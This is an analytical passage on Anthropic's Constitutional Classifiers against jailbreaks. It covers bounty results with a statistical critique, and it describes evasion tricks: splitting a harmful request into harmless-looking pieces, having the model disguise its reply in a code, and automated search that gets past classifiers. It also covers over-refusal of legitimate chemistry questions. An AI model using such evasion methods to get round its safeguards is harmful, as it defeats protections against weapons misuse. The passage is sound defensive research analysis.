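Nearly all of that reduction comes from assuming that a failed step ends the attempt. If the novice can instead notice a failed step and retry it once, with the same chance of success, success per step rises from 77% to about 95%, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps rises to 6.6%. An unguarded novice who could also retry would finish 88% of the time, so the guard now reduces success by a factor of about 13. The argument for stopping universal jailbreaks still holds, but the benefit depends heavily on how well people can recover from bad instructions.

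### What the 0.38-point rise in refusals means

After the bounty, Sharma and colleagues built a version with a much longer list of rules defining harmless content, recalibrated thresholds and smaller classifiers. On 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Some attempts used disguises absent from training, but all were fixed in advance. The researchers picked the thresholds that caught the most attempts in their jailbreak dataset, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

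On 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic notes that this rise was not statistically significant, which would be a fair description if the conversations tested with and without the classifiers were separate samples. The researchers' account suggests that they used the same conversations for both. If so, the classifiers caused the extra refusals, and the only uncertainty is how many there would be in a larger sample. A 95% interval based on 19 cases runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points, which excludes zero.

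The classifiers block harmless requests more often for people who work with chemicals. Among 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% beyond those the main model refused. They flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU. Larger classifiers flagged fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, so the errors seem to arise partly because small models cannot distinguish advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry.

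### Why more training data was not enough

In their paper on the second generation, Cunningham and colleagues describe two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the first design. An attacker could split a request into pieces that each looked harmless to the prompt classifier. An attacker could also have the main model disguise its reply, so that the reply classifier could not recognise the subject without the prompt.

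Both tricks make the main model less capable. Two attacks that combined them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on the hardest GPQA questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the difference between the two suggests that attackers could find a version that reduces the model's capability less.

More examples would not have solved the second problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 identically worded replies describe how to combine certain "flavourings". In 999 of them the word refers to food, in one it is a code for something harmful, and only the prompt shows which is which. A classifier that sees only the reply can at best learn that such text is harmful one time in a thousand, so it must pass them all or block them all, however long it trains.

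As a partial workaround, the first generation's prompt classifier also learned to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, whatever the code was for. This blocks people who are only playing with ciphers, and it fails when the classifier doesn't detect that the user and model have agreed on a code.

The second generation replaced the separate classifiers with the exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and reply together. Cunningham and colleagues gave the whole exchange to the classifier they had trained to read prompts, without any special training for the task. A request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to put them together in its reply.

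The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the added context, because the new system also replaced the small model that checked replies with a larger one. This increased the computation needed for the safeguards by 50%. The old system also guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the new one guarded Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt that this had much effect.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities against two

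Cunningham and colleagues compared the old design, the exchange classifier, a two-stage version that uses less compute, and the final system. They ran a bounty on each and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The p-value column is calculated from their counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | One-sided p against the old design | Computing cost, old design = 100 | Real traffic refused |
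|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers (old design) | 13 | 695,000 | – | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.25 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.11 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.15 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had 0.9 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries and the old design 1.9. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's summary of the work, describes this as cutting successful jailbreaks by more than half. But the attackers also sent the exchange classifier only a third as many queries. If the two systems were equally hard to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 226 in 921 chance of turning up in the newer one. The probability that it would have two or fewer is

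$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}\left(\frac{226}{921}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{695}{921}\right)^{15-k}\approx 0.25$$

A gap at least this large in favour of the new system would appear by chance about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the new system's rate runs from about one-twentieth to twice the old system's rate. Anthropic would have needed roughly two million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate.

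The single vulnerability found in the final system is no more conclusive. The system's true rate could be as high as 2.4 per 100,000 queries, which is above the rate observed for the old design. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and a p-value of about 0.045. This is weak evidence that the newer designs are better as a group, since nobody planned the comparison in advance.

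All these calculations treat each query as a separate chance of success, but people build on earlier attempts and share ideas. For the two later versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and showed participants sample questions with their marking criteria. Those changes should have helped the attackers, which counts in favour of the newer systems. But a shorter campaign gives attackers less time to develop a difficult attack. The one strategy that answered all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to find, while the four against the old design took 27 hours on average. With only one case for the exchange classifier, this comparison is suggestive at best.

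### The final system and its probe

The exchange classifier took too much compute to run on all traffic. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing its reply. The probe adds almost no compute, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For those exchanges, the final score weights the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%. The probe isn't a guard model in the strict sense, since it works only inside the main model.

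Training a probe to judge unfinished replies raises a problem with labels. A harmful reply may open with two harmless sentences, yet its label applies to the whole exchange. If the same opening appears equally often in harmful and harmless replies, ordinary training pushes its score towards 0.5, and the probe becomes useless at that point. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weight the loss at each position by

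$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

They set $\tau$ to 1, so if the opening of a harmful reply scores −4 and a later passage scores 2, the later passage gets about 400 times the weight. The probe can therefore keep scoring the opening as harmless. In a harmless reply, the same formula puts most of the weight on the worst false alarm, the one that would have stopped the reply. Averaging and weighting each reduced the attack success rate, and using both worked best.

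On about 7,000 stored exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe and a small classifier did better together than either did alone, and they tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic adds that attackers will find it harder to manipulate a model's internal state than its output, but stored attacks can't test this, because nobody wrote them to evade the probe.

Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, and none of them got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. In a shadow deployment (a trial alongside the live service) between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026, the system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, a million queries a day would lead to 500 refusals a day, some of which might be justified.

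Anthropic calls this an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals over an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000, and it came from classifiers with different thresholds and a policy that covered only chemical weapons. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused 0.073% of real traffic. The final system refuses about a third less than that, though slightly more than the two versions before it. Compute fell much further, by a factor of nearly 30 from the old design, to about 1% of what the main model uses.

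### Attacks from outside the bounty

Anthropic designed these bounties, set the questions, graded the answers and published the results. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to Anthropic's paper that experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty therefore measured what several hundred motivated people could do within its rules, which is less than a specialist team can do.

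Two later papers, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), reported that automated search can produce jailbreaks that evade deployed classifiers, including Anthropic's, with little loss in answer quality. Both generations of classifiers made attacks harder for people working by hand, but neither was enough to stop an attacker with good tools.

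Anthropic reports better results for Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. In a statement that month, the company said that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards, which cover cybersecurity and other subjects. It said that none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak, and that many users had complained the safeguards were too broad. Given these complaints, it is unclear whether the new classifiers separate attacks from ordinary work better or simply refuse more.

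Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports an outside test that replayed known jailbreaks from 0DIN's collection. Of these, 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The count covers the whole system, so better training of the main model may explain part of the fall. The 11 is also a minimum, because 0DIN had to cut its testing short. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 redeployed*, 2026).

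### What monitoring, account bans and fast patches add

In the bounties and the demo, people could keep attacking after hundreds of refusals. The operator of a live service can review an account's whole history, where a search for a jailbreak is conspicuous. Davies and colleagues note that their automated search sets off many flags, and they recommend monitoring across batches of queries because single exchanges are hard to defend.

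The bounty figures suggest that a human attacker would have far more queries refused than an ordinary user. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused. At the average pace of about 114 queries an hour, 30 hours of work on the final system's one vulnerability would mean about 3,400 queries and at least 170 refusals. An ordinary user, refused 0.05% of the time, would have to send about 340,000 queries to get 170 refusals.

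A simple ban rule would still suspend legitimate users, because some get far more false alarms than others. If a service suspended any account with five refusals in 1,000 queries, a typical user would almost never reach the limit, but a chemist facing the first generation's 3.4% false-alarm rate would reach it within about 150 queries. Someone needs to read the flagged exchanges before closing an account, or at least compare the account with others that ask about the same subject.

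Bans also do little against a person who receives a finished jailbreak from someone else, since that person may never trigger a flag.

Fast patches are meant for that case. Anthropic kept the classifiers unchanged during the demo, but on a live service it could have investigated the most persistent participants and retrained the classifiers before the first participant succeeded on the sixth day. Anthropic's Transparency Hub describes such a process, in which the company updates its classifiers based on how people use its models, takes reports from outsiders and runs private bounties. Once someone notices an attack, methods like Rapid Response can quickly turn a single example into training data.

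Patching a classifier can also make it block more harmless requests. When Anthropic changed how Fable 5 restricts help with developing advanced AI models, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as the company refined its classifiers against new threats. A developer who patches quickly has less time to write the harmless examples that kept refusals low in both generations, and to search the patched classifier for new gaps.

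Monitoring and patches suit the misuse these classifiers were built for, because a person who needs dozens of detailed answers has to keep using the jailbreak. If the operator closes the account or repairs the classifier after the tenth answer, that person still lacks the remaining steps.
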